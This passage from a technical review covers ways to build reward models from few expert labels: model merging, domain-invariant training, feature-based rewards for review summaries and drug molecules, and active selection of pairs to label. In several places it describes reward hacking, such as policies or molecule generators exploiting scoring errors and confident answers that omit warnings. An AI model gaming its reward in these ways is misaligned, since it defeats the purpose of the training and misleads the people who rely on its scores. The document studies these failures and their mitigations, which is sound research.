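Huang and colleagues call the gains limited and inconsistent, and recommend using a strong general model with reference answers instead. That is sensible advice for Qwen3-8B, but the older Qwen2.5-7B gained about seven points from scalar training and five from generative training. Scalar training on the full dataset raised Qwen2.5-7B's score and lowered Qwen3-8B's, bringing both to about 73% although they had started ten points apart. This suggests that the data largely determined the result.

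The fall probably has more to do with the mix of training data than with the loss of step-by-step reasoning. With its extended reasoning switched off, the untrained Qwen3-8B still scored 76.6%, although it continued to write a short explanation before each verdict. After scalar training on exam questions, Qwen3-8B improved from 76% to 78% on legal knowledge but fell from 80% to 72% on case analysis and from 71% to 66% on drafting. The generative version improved on every level except knowledge. Generative training may have preserved more of the model's general skill because the model keeps using its ability to read and compare text.

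For a project with a few hundred expert labels, these results suggest first measuring a prompted judge's accuracy, using the labels as a test set. Training would be worthwhile only if it improved on that accuracy. With 300 test pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the project could detect a ten-point change but could not reliably detect a three-point one.

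### Averaging a reward model with a specialist model

Preference data is scarce in most fields, but ordinary training text is easier to find, and many specialised language models are free to download. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined such a model with a general reward model without further training. Both models had to start from the same base model, here LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. One copy was trained as a reward model on general preference pairs, and another was trained to solve maths problems.

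The method averages the corresponding weights of the two models:

merged = λ · domain model + (1 − λ) · reward model

It applies this to the transformer layers, which make up most of the network, and to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. A token that only one model uses keeps that model's embedding. The scoring layer comes unchanged from the reward model, because the maths model has no equivalent.

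The common starting point makes the average meaningful. Let D be the change that maths training made to the base weights and R the change that preference training made. Then

merged = λ(base + D) + (1 − λ)(base + R) = base + λD + (1 − λ)R

With λ at 0.35, the merged model keeps the full base, 35% of the maths changes and 65% of the preference changes. Averaging two models built from different bases would usually produce nonsense, because they have no shared base weights to preserve. A high λ also causes problems, because the scoring layer was fitted to the original reward model's features and merging changes those features. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy dropped at high values and recommend a λ between 0.2 and 0.5.

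The adapted reward model was tested on maths and coding pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and on choosing the best of 16 answers to school maths problems from GSM8K. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are maths models based on LLaMA-2.

| Reward model | RewardBench maths | RewardBench code | Best-of-16 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 68.2 | 78.9 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the small maths validation set | 68.7 | 79.1 | 35.2 |
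| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a coding model | 71.8 | 84.3 | – |

Choosing λ requires a small set of labelled pairs from the field, and the second row shows what happened when Lin and colleagues trained on such pairs instead. They used the maths pairs from another benchmark. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 84% to 90%, but the improvement didn't carry over to the other tests. Using the scarce labels only to choose λ worked much better than using them to adjust the model's billions of weights.

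Merging improved the reward models' accuracy on pairs much more than it improved the answers they chose. A 17-point gain on RewardBench maths came with a gain of about 5 points on GSM8K. With a reward model and a maths model based on Mistral, accuracy on the pairs rose from 55% to 85%, but the best-of-16 score rose by only 2.4 points. Merging with the coding model didn't change the best-of-16 score on a set of programming problems, which Lin and colleagues attribute to how few correct answers there were to choose from.

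Merging also preserves the reward model's existing weaknesses. The LLaMA-2 reward model ranked 44.6% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, worse than guessing, and merging with MAmmoTH left it at 43.8%. Its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. A hospital that merged this reward model with a medical language model might get one that recognises more drug names but still scores unsafe answers above safe ones.

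Lin and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models and only maths and code, and they name medicine, finance and law as open questions. They didn't use a merged reward model for reinforcement learning, so their work doesn't show whether a policy would find new errors to exploit. LegalOne-8B and the medical image models were weak judges, which is a reason for caution, but not a decisive one, because a merged model takes its scoring layer and most of its preference training from the general reward model. A law firm could test whether merging works for law with little compute, because trying 20 values of λ requires no training.

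In the later paper *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged text reward models with models that can read images, since training a reward model on images is expensive. Besides plain averaging, they tried methods that discard some of the weight changes before combining the rest, which can stop the two sets of changes from interfering with each other. The same approach might suit radiology, where written preferences are easier to collect than judgements about scans.

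*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes merging a reward model with its base model. In the formula above, this shrinks R without adding D. Merging might have helped Qwen3-8B, which lost accuracy during scalar training on legal pairs, by restoring part of the original model's judgement. The researchers trained the scoring layer alone before unfreezing other layers, which helps keep the two models close enough to average.

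*UMM-RM* (2025) uses a merged reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO, a step missing from DogeRM. To reduce reward hacking, the method trains several copies of some layers inside one reward model and then merges them. It does not add knowledge of a new field.

### Making two fields look alike

Many hospitals have thousands of unlabelled questions and answers. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, present a method called DIAL that uses such text together with labelled pairs from an easier field, known as the source. The unlabelled field is the target. DIAL trains the reward model to rank the source pairs correctly while making its internal representations of source and target answers hard to tell apart. In simplified form, the loss is

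loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + W

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on source pairs. The second, W, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. A small network, the critic, learns to give higher outputs for source answers than for target answers, under a limit on how steeply its output can change, and W is the difference between the two average outputs. Training alternates between updating the critic to increase this difference and updating the language model's representations to reduce it.

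Wu and Choudhury justify the method with a bound on the target error. If K limits how fast the reward can change as its input changes, then

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

Training reduces both terms on the right. The tests used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the first, the source was English posts from a legal advice forum and the target was the same kind of post in Korean. DIAL raised accuracy on Korean pairs to 68%, from 60% with source training alone, almost matching the 69% from training on labelled Korean pairs.

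Another test used ten labelled pairs from a Chinese safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled examples. Average accuracy over three choices of the ten pairs rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. This is impressive for ten labels, but the individual results ranged from 85% to 97%, so accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the experts label. The task was also unusually clear-cut, since a reward model trained on the full set of labels got every test pair right. Labels from specialists who disagree about a treatment would provide a much weaker pattern to extend to the unlabelled examples.

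DIAL's hardest test is closer to what a specialised field faces. The source data were short fragments of student essays with human scores, and the target data were whole essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, only about a seventh of the way to the 0.86 achieved by training on labelled essays. A simpler method that didn't use the target text did equally well.

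DIAL can also remove information that matters. Suppose only medical answers mention kidney function. That feature helps the critic tell medical answers from everyday ones, so training pushes the language model to drop it from the representation. Ranking the everyday pairs doesn't require the feature, so the reward model may lose the ability to recognise a dose that is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease.

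A second failure can occur even when the representation keeps every useful feature. If it records only whether an answer is reassuring or urgent, and each type makes up half of the answers in both fields, the two sets of representations are identical and W is zero. If everyday raters prefer reassurance, the reward model can rank all their pairs correctly by rewarding it. In an emergency department, where the urgent answer is usually right, the same rule would rank most pairs the wrong way round. The bound therefore applies to learned representations only under the further assumption that good target answers end up near good source answers rather than bad ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the problem with a toy example in which the model matches fruit with vegetables and learns the wrong rule. They suggest using more varied target data, but a small set of expert-labelled target pairs would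 at least reveal the reversal.

A third difficulty, known from older theory on classifiers, is that making representations match across fields can cause errors. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that it must do so when the mix of correct labels differs between the fields. Suppose 50% of everyday answers are acceptable but only 20% of medical ones. If the representations match perfectly, any classifier that uses them accepts the same share q in both fields. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.5| on everyday answers and |q − 0.2| on medical ones, so the two rates add up to at least 30%, whatever q is. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that, in such cases, closer matching increases the combined error.

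This result need not apply to a reward model that only ranks answers to the same question, because a lower share of good answers does not necessarily change the order within any pair. It does apply if a clinic uses a reward threshold to decide which answers are safe to send.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during PPO training, treating the policy's latest answers as the target after each round. On prompts that the policy should either answer or refuse, true performance rose faster than with a fixed reward model. Adapting to the policy's changing answers this way costs less than collecting the fresh expert labels discussed in the previous section, but it can't replace them. If the policy learns to omit warnings while sounding confident, matching its new answers to the old ones gives the reward model no evidence that the omission is a mistake.

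### Adapting a judge with a few hundred labels

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few hundred labels to adapt a judge that has already learned to compare answers well. The judge, based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, writes out a discussion between several imagined evaluators before giving a verdict. It learned to do this first from real discussions between larger language models and then through reinforcement learning.

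To adapt the judge to a new type of evaluation, Qian and colleagues collect labelled pairs and have the larger models discuss each one. They keep between 200 and 500 discussions that reach the labelled verdict and train the judge on them with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This took about five minutes on eight GPUs. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks before and after adaptation.

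| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5 | 77.9 | 3.5 |
| RewardBench | 91.3 | 93.3 | 2.0 |
| RM-Bench | 87.5 | 90.0 | 2.5 |
| PPE | 45.6 | 46.7 | 1.1 |

On the two benchmarks where the researchers varied the number of examples, even 200 improved accuracy, and the benefit levelled off beyond 500. The gains were modest but consistent improvements over an already strong judge. The legal study of unsupported answers and refusals, described earlier, achieved much larger gains with a similarly small number of pairs, but it taught one narrow skill that the original models largely lacked.

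Qian and colleagues describe these four benchmarks as domains, but all of them test general tasks such as reasoning, coding and chat. Some of the adaptation data came from questions with known answers, and a language model wrote the wrong alternatives. A reward model can probably learn to recognise such mistakes more easily than the differences between two plausible treatment plans.

The filter could cause more trouble in a specialised field. It discards every pair on which the larger models disagree with the human label, and those are the pairs where an expert's label adds information that the models lack. If a pharmacist labels 500 pairs and the models miss the same drug interaction in 50 of them, the judge trains only on the other 450 and doesn't learn the correction.

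## Small reward models built on features that experts choose

Adapting a general reward model still means adjusting many weights with few labels. If experts can name what matters in an answer, a project can measure those things directly and use the labels only to learn how much each one counts. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of a few features:

r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + … + w_d f_d(x, y)

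Each f measures one property of answer y to question x, and the comparisons have to determine only the d weights. For the warfarin question, f₁ could be 1 if the answer mentions the drug interaction and 0 if it doesn't, and f₂ could rate clarity from 0 to 5. With weights of 2 and 0.3, answer A (interaction mentioned, clarity 3) scores 2.9 and answer B (no mention, clarity 5) scores 1.5. The gap is 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 80% of raters will choose A.

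### Fewer weights to learn

With 7 features and 940 comparisons, the √(d/n) term in Zhu and colleagues' error limit is about 0.09. A reward model that learns a weight for each of a language model's 4,096 internal features would need about 550,000 comparisons to reach the same value, and one that retrains the whole language model adjusts billions of weights. However, the limit assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so it doesn't include any error from leaving out a relevant feature.

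Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, tested the idea on general chatbot data. A language model scored each answer on 13 features, including factuality, readability and level of detail, and the researchers added length as a 14th. They then fitted a weight for each feature to human comparisons. They also fitted two models to separate samples and compared the scores, to see how much the result depended on which pairs were in the dataset. The feature-based models' scores became consistent at about 500 pairs per sample. Scores from ordinary reward models with 3 billion parameters agreed poorly, especially when data was scarce.

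The features also helped to pick better answers. When each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, an LLM judge preferred the feature-based model's choice to a random answer 74% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model. On a second dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, too close to show which model was better. One of the 13 features was helpfulness, so the language model that scored it was already doing part of the evaluation. Consistency between two models also doesn't show that they are accurate, because models limited to the same features share the same blind spots.

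### Review summaries from 940 pairs

In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) used seven features to train a model that summarises customer reviews of products. They chose the features in discussions with experts from an e-commerce platform. A small language model, Mistral-7B, read the reviews and the summary and scored each feature from 0 to 5, following written instructions. Three researchers with experience in this kind of summarisation then picked the better summary in 940 pairs, and their agreement was 0.63 by Fleiss's kappa. The table gives the average feature scores of the summaries they preferred and rejected.

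| Feature | Meaning of a score of 5 | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | Covers every aspect of the product that reviewers mention | 3.69 | 2.84 |
| Opinion faithfulness | Reports all opinions correctly | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Opinion coverage | Includes all the reviewers' opinions | 3.92 | 3.22 |
| Conciseness | Complete, with nothing to cut | 4.05 | 3.44 |
| Relevance | Stays on the product | 4.10 | 3.10 |
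| Hallucination | Invents nothing | 3.99 | 2.79 |
| Language correctness | No grammatical errors | 4.50 | 3.32 |

The reward model is a small neural network that turns the seven scores into one number. Nath and colleagues trained only this network and left Mistral-7B unchanged. They then raised and lowered each feature slightly to see how much the reward changed. Hallucination had the most influence, which fits the annotators' report that they rejected summaries mainly for invented content.

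Preferred summaries scored higher on every feature, which Nath and colleagues take as evidence that the features capture what people value. But they were also rated more concise, even though they averaged 85 words and the other summaries averaged 67. Mistral-7B's seven feature scores may partly reflect a single overall rating of each summary. If so, the influence of any one feature is hard to interpret.

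The researchers' claim of a 21-fold saving in preference data compares their 940 pairs with the roughly 20,000 in the smallest public preference dataset they knew of. They didn't measure the saving, since that dataset covers a different task and they never trained an ordinary reward model on review summaries. The closest comparison is with a model they trained with DPO on the same 940 pairs. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on one of their test sets. ROUGE-L compares the word sequences in a summary with those in a reference summary.

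| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 14.7 |
| DPO on the 940 pairs | 15.0 |
| Supervised training on machine-written summaries | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain average of the seven features | 18.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward learned from the 940 pairs | 19.2 |

Most of the improvement over earlier work came from the new training summaries, which Mistral-7B wrote. Compared with the plain average, which needs no preference labels, the 940 labels added only about 0.4 points on this test and between 0.1 and 0.8 on five similar test sets. The labels seem to have mattered more for invented content. The policy trained on the learned reward averaged 4.07 on the hallucination feature, compared with 3.09 for the policy trained on the plain average, which gives that feature only a seventh of the weight.

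Three other specialists ranked summaries of reviews for 32 products, and preferred the new policy's summaries to those of the best earlier system 68% of the time. With so few products, that figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, and it also includes the benefit of the new training summaries.

The study is weak evidence on reward hacking because the policy could not discover new kinds of summary that exploit errors in Mistral-7B's scoring. Scoring new summaries during training would have taken a lot of compute, so the policy learned only from summaries already in the dataset, whose features the researchers had computed in advance.

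### Thirty-five chemists at Novartis

Experts can choose features only if they know what drives their judgements, and the Novartis chemists in Kutchukian and colleagues' study did not. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), a later Novartis team, Choung, Vianello and colleagues, showed 35 chemists pairs of molecules. They asked which one the chemists would follow up early in a search for a drug, but didn't ask why. They kept the question vague so that chemists would answer quickly and by intuition.

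In two pilot rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs and saw 20 of them again. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Kappa between a chemist's first and second answers to the repeated pairs was 0.60 and 0.59. If carelessness alone caused the disagreement, two chemists would agree about as often as one chemist agrees with his own earlier answers. They agreed much less, so the chemists probably had different preferences as well. The estimate of self-agreement is rough, though, because it rests on only 20 pairs, and some chemists may have remembered their earlier answers.

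Choung and colleagues judged the agreement good enough to continue. They collected more than 5,000 further answers over several months, never showing the same pair to two chemists, and treated all 35 chemists as a single rater. This makes good use of scarce labels, as the earlier arithmetic on repeated labelling suggests, but the score blends their tastes. After every 1,000 answers, they chose new pairs that the model was uncertain about, as the next section explains.

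The model is a neural network with two identical branches, one for each molecule. Each branch receives a fingerprint, which is a list of 2,048 numbers counting small arrangements of atoms in the molecule, and a set of computed properties such as surface area. Each branch outputs a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted choice. These features are standard descriptions of any molecule, and nobody picked them to match what chemists care about. Because the model has more than 2,000 features, it needs many more comparisons than a model with seven features.

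The researchers measured the model's accuracy by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "first molecule preferred" to a random pair in which the chemist chose the first molecule than to one in which the chemist chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In cross-validation, which tests the model on pairs held out of training, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to more than 0.74 with 5,000. It was still rising at 5,000, so more pairs would probably have helped. On the pilot pairs, it levelled off at around 0.75 after the first three batches, perhaps because the pilots were small.

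Disagreement between chemists also limits how high AUROC can go. If the share of chemists who prefer the first molecule were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across pairs, two chemists would agree on two thirds of pairs, giving a kappa of 0.33, close to the value in the second pilot. Even a model that predicted every share exactly would reach an AUROC of only 0.83. On that assumption, training on 5,000 pairs had already raised the model's AUROC about three quarters of the way from random guessing to this maximum.

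The learned score correlated at no more than about 0.4 with any standard computed property, including QED, a widely used formula for how drug-like a molecule is. Choung and colleagues conclude that the score captures something new, although a combination of several properties might reproduce much of it. The score also separated approved drugs from random computer-generated molecules far better than QED did. Some of that advantage arose because the drugs were larger. When the researchers left out the larger drug-like molecules, QED did well too.

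### Stopping before the score runs out

Choung and colleagues then used the score to steer a program that generates molecules. The best-scoring molecules looked reasonable, with structures common in real drugs. But the researchers found it useful to constrain or stop the program once scores neared the limits seen in their data, about −9 and 9. Beyond that point, the program produced odd molecules, some of them chemically invalid. They attribute this to the program exploiting the score on kinds of molecules that the model had never seen.

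The way they built the dataset helps to explain this. Before the main rounds, they removed very small molecules, very large ones, and those with known problematic groups, so that chemists wouldn't waste time on hopeless choices. The chemists therefore never got to reject such molecules, and the training data didn't show that they should score low. If a certain ring improved the score of ordinary molecules, the model might keep raising the score as the program added more rings. Stopping at the limit of the observed scores keeps the program from producing molecules whose scores are the most extreme extrapolations. It doesn't catch a strange molecule with an ordinary score, so the original filters have to stay in place during generation. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on drug design, similarly recommends combining a light preference model with fixed limits that always apply.

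### Comparing measured properties

A chemist can also compare the properties of two molecules directly. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents CheapVS, a system for virtual screening, the search of a large library of molecules for promising drugs. Screening programs commonly rank molecules by how strongly each is predicted to bind to the target protein. But a change that strengthens binding can make a molecule less soluble or more toxic, and chemists normally weigh these properties by hand at the end.

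CheapVS learns the trade-off between properties during the search. For each target, a chemist compared pairs of molecules on four or five properties, such as predicted binding strength, toxicity and solubility. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function and its uncertainty at each point, converts these comparisons into a single score for each molecule. Unlike in a weighted sum, extra binding strength can add less to the score of a toxic molecule than to that of a safe one. The system uses the score to pick the next molecules, estimates their binding strength with a slower and more accurate program, and repeats.

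One chemist supplied about 2,200 comparisons in roughly ten hours, or 16 seconds each, a tiny fraction of the time ProMedical's physicians needed. Dang and colleagues tested CheapVS on a library of 100,000 molecules that included known drugs for two proteins, EGFR (a target of cancer drugs) and DRD2 (a target of antipsychotics). After screening 6% of the library, CheapVS had found up to 16 of the 37 EGFR drugs and 37 of the 58 DRD2 drugs. Random screening would be expected to find two or three of each, and screening by binding strength alone also did worse than CheapVS.

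The result shows that a few thousand quick comparisons of measured properties can guide a useful search. It is less clear how well the system would find new drugs, because a chemist may favour property profiles that resemble familiar ones. Because CheapVS selects from a fixed library, it can't create molecules that exploit errors in the predicted properties, as a molecule generator or a language model can, though it can still pick a molecule whose predicted properties are wrong.

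### When a feature is missing

A reward built on a few features fails badly if it leaves out an important one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies situations in which desirable attributes compete for limited resources. It proves that if a reward increases with some attributes and omits the others, and optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

Suppose a medical chatbot's answers are limited to 200 words, and its reward has features for dosage, side effects and clarity but not for interactions with other drugs. Any sentence about interactions takes space from content that earns reward, so the highest-scoring answer contains none. Collecting more preference comparisons would make the weights on the three features more accurate, but the highest-scoring answer would still leave out interactions.

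Omitting a feature can also distort the weights on the others. A model with a feature for length but none for interactions may learn the length shortcut described earlier. Developers can look for missing features by showing experts the pairs that the reward model confidently gets wrong and asking what decided each preference.

*Metis*, which introduces software for collecting chemists' feedback, reports that many chemists have trouble translating their knowledge into a reward function. In *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) therefore break down chemists' likes and dislikes into interpretable features to infer the reasons behind them. This also makes it possible to give a chemist's judgements more weight on the properties that he or she knows best.

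Language models can propose features too. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate criteria for a task, then used human ratings to select about five and weight them. For product descriptions, with only 57 rated examples for training, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.38 with human ratings on new examples. An LLM judge reached 0.27, and a small language model fine-tuned to predict the ratings from raw text reached 0.05. The study of review summaries lacked this comparison, which strongly favours features when labels are very scarce. On the three larger datasets where the researchers varied the number of ratings, accuracy levelled off at about 80.

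Adding every plausible feature to avoid omissions can reduce accuracy. On Ryan and colleagues' two smallest datasets, adding a bank of 48 existing metrics to the generated criteria lowered accuracy. With so few ratings, some irrelevant metrics matched them by chance. Because such matches can occur, the researchers want experts to review the selected criteria.

Other recent methods keep the language model's own features. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds response length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt to a numerical representation of the text, and predicts 83% of choices correctly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) automatically extracts interpretable features from inside a reward model. Either approach may pick up something that experts forgot to mention, but both use a large number of features,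 which brings back much of the need for data.

### When a feature can be gamed

Even a complete list of features can fail if the policy can raise a measurement without improving what it stands for. If Mistral-7B rates confident, well-organised summaries as free of invention, training can produce confident summaries that invent things. Having few weights doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the feature. In simulated tests by Go and colleagues, true quality fell behind the reward later with the feature-based model than with an ordinary reward model, but the gap still grew as N increased in best-of-N sampling.

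One partial defence is to cap each feature. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Mode Matters*, reward a molecule generator for contacts with several regions of a target protein as well as for overall binding strength. The reward for each region stops rising once the average number of contacts per site reaches 10. They keep these rewards separate and train the generator under many weightings instead of fixing one total score. The program samples these weightings; chemists don't choose them. A cap limits how much the generator can gain from one faulty measurement, but contacts that exist only in the simulation can still earn reward up to the cap.

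Experts can also correct a model that predicts one of the features in the reward. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, a chemist reviews generated molecules that a model predicts will act on DRD2, and uses a slider to show how far they agree with each prediction. A setting of 40% counts as disagreement with 60% confidence. The model is retrained on these ratings, and the rest of the reward stays the same. The chemist can therefore correct a false prediction without deciding how to weigh activity against toxicity.

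### Why molecules suit this approach better than advice

A program can compute a molecule's weight, rings and fingerprint from its structure and get the same result every time. A generator can change those features only by changing the molecule. Predicted toxicity and binding strength are less reliable because they come from models that make errors, but a laboratory can eventually test them. With medical or legal advice, the features that matter most are whether the advice is correct and whether it omits anything important. Measuring these requires a judge who understands the case, and the reward model was supposed to remove the need for one.

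Comparisons of molecules also share a single scale, because every chemist at Novartis answered the same question. Their comparisons link all the molecules, so a score means the same thing throughout the library, but comparisons of advice link only answers to the same question. A project can use one set of features for all questions, though the right weights may differ between questions. For example, a warning about kidney function may be vital in an answer about one drug but distracting in an answer about a sprained ankle.

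Review summaries fall in between. The customer reviews contain everything needed to check a summary, and the same seven features apply whether the product is a kettle or a laptop. Specialised tasks with a similar form, such as summarising a patient's records or extracting the terms of a contract, are probably the best candidates for this approach outside chemistry. Even in chemistry, *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* notes that experts routinely spot problems that automated scores leave out, including toxic breakdown products, difficult synthesis and existing patents. It recommends that experts periodically review the generated molecules and add constraints when they find the reward being exploited.

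## Choosing which answers experts should compare

Developers can also save expert time by choosing which answers experts compare, which is called active learning. The Novartis team did this by picking new pairs of molecules after every 1,000 comparisons.

### Why random pairs waste labels

Suppose the policy writes two answers about warfarin that warn of the same drug interaction in slightly different words. A pharmacist needs as long to compare them as she would for any other pair, but her choice provides almost no information. Her time is also largely wasted when one answer in a pair is clearly better and the reward model already ranks it higher.

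If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one label carries this much information about the weight of a feature:

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two answers on that feature)²

Here p is the probability that the rater picks the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a label on an evenly matched pair gives about five times as much information as a label on a lopsided pair with the same feature differences. For two near-identical answers p is also 50%, but a label gives almost no information because the feature differences are close to zero. The most useful pairs differ in something that matters and have a winner that is hard to predict, and random sampling finds them only by chance.

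### One round of selection

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of preference collection into five steps. Language models write several candidate answers to each question. A reward model predicts a score for each answer, with a margin of uncertainty. A selection rule picks two of the answers, and a rater compares them. The developers then refit the reward model on all the labels collected so far and start the next round.

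The uncertainty usually comes from an ensemble, described earlier as a defence during training. To save computation, many teams train several small scoring networks on top of one shared language model. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, instead use a single network and estimate uncertainty by calculating how far the roughly 512 weights in its last layer could move without fitting the labels much worse.

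The choice between such methods may matter less than the underlying model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of them and finds that the language model's size and starting weights have the largest effect. It concludes that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. It also counts the pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly with high confidence. These errors are especially harmful in active learning, because a rule that selects uncertain pairs won't send them to an expert.

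### Disagreement that more labels cannot remove

Suppose three scoring networks predict that the first answer in a pair will win with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. For a second pair, all three predict 50%. The average is 50% both times, but only the first pair shows a lack of data. The networks fit the existing labels but extrapolate differently to that pair, so a new label would be evidence against at least one of them. On the second pair, specialists may be split, as they were between surgery and monitoring for prostate cancer, and more labels won't change that. Selecting pairs with averages near 50% can't distinguish the two cases, but selecting pairs with the widest spread of predictions would pick the first.

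*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separately measures uncertainty from lack of data, using the spread between models, and uncertainty from disagreement, using the spread between people's ratings. The second measure needs several people to rate the same answer, which is expensive when the raters are specialists. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) finds that the spread between models and the uncertainty in a single model's prediction complement each other.

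Separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty doesn't guarantee good choices. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), which studies emotion labels for text, the estimate of irreducible uncertainty had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with annotator disagreement on validation data, and somewhat less on test data. But when the same model was used to choose which examples to label, performance collapsed under BALD, a rule that selects examples on which plausible models disagree, while it remained stable under random selection.

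### Ten times fewer labels, from a simulated rater

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In March 2026 Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

| Algorithm | Source of the answers | Pair to label | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Once all labels are in |
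| Periodic | Latest policy | Random | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 answers | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of 16 answers with the most uncertain winner | Every 64 labels |

The information-directed version adds an ensemble of 100 members to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each member is the sum of two small networks, one that keeps its random initial weights and one that learns from the labels. The trained networks can compensate for the random ones where there are many labels, so the members come to agree there, but the random networks keep them apart where labels are few. For each prompt, the system checks all 120 possible pairs of the 16 answers and picks the pair for which the members' predicted choice probabilities vary most. For a prompt about classifying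 a remark on water intake as positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

Online training with frequent updates improved the policy for a while and then made it collapse. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal. The signal for an answer is normally the predicted probability that it beats the other answer, minus one half. If one answer has an 80% chance of winning, it gets +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. With a nudge of 0.05 (an illustrative value), they get +0.35 and −0.25. This plausibly helps because making an answer less likely shifts probability to other answers, including ones that nobody has compared, and the nudge weakens that effect. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version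 of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

The information-directed version matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Choosing which pairs to label explains only part of this gain, because online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training.

This experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. The model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, and the prompts covered general tasks such as writing, coding and summarising. The simulation included random choices between close answers, but not fatigue or questions outside a rater's expertise. Even the reduced number of labels is large for a specialised field. At the 30 minutes per pair that ProMedical's physicians needed, 20,000 labels would take 10,000 hours.

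The researchers also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels matching a billion offline ones, by extrapolating from curves fitted to the measured win rates. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as it used. A large saving can also correspond to a modest difference in quality, because if quality grows as slowly with data as Aouad and colleagues found, a method that makes the policy slightly better will appear to save an enormous number of labels.

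### Close calls or clear contrasts

ActiveUltraFeedback tested selection rules on answers from 30 open language models, with an LLM judge in place of human raters. Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO on each resulting dataset. The table shows how much each improved on the starting model, measured by RewardBench 2 for the reward model and the average of four benchmarks for the policy.

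| Pair selected | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely best and one likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's answer over a 0.6-billion one's, without a label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

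The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than random selection and didn't clearly improve the reward model. Choosing pairs with large gaps worked much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones, although reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

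This seems to contradict the DeepMind result, but the candidates were very different. Thirty models of unequal ability produce many answers that differ clearly in quality, whereas 16 answers from one policy are mostly of similar quality. The training methods also differed, as DPO used a fixed dataset while the DeepMind policy kept learning from an updated reward model.

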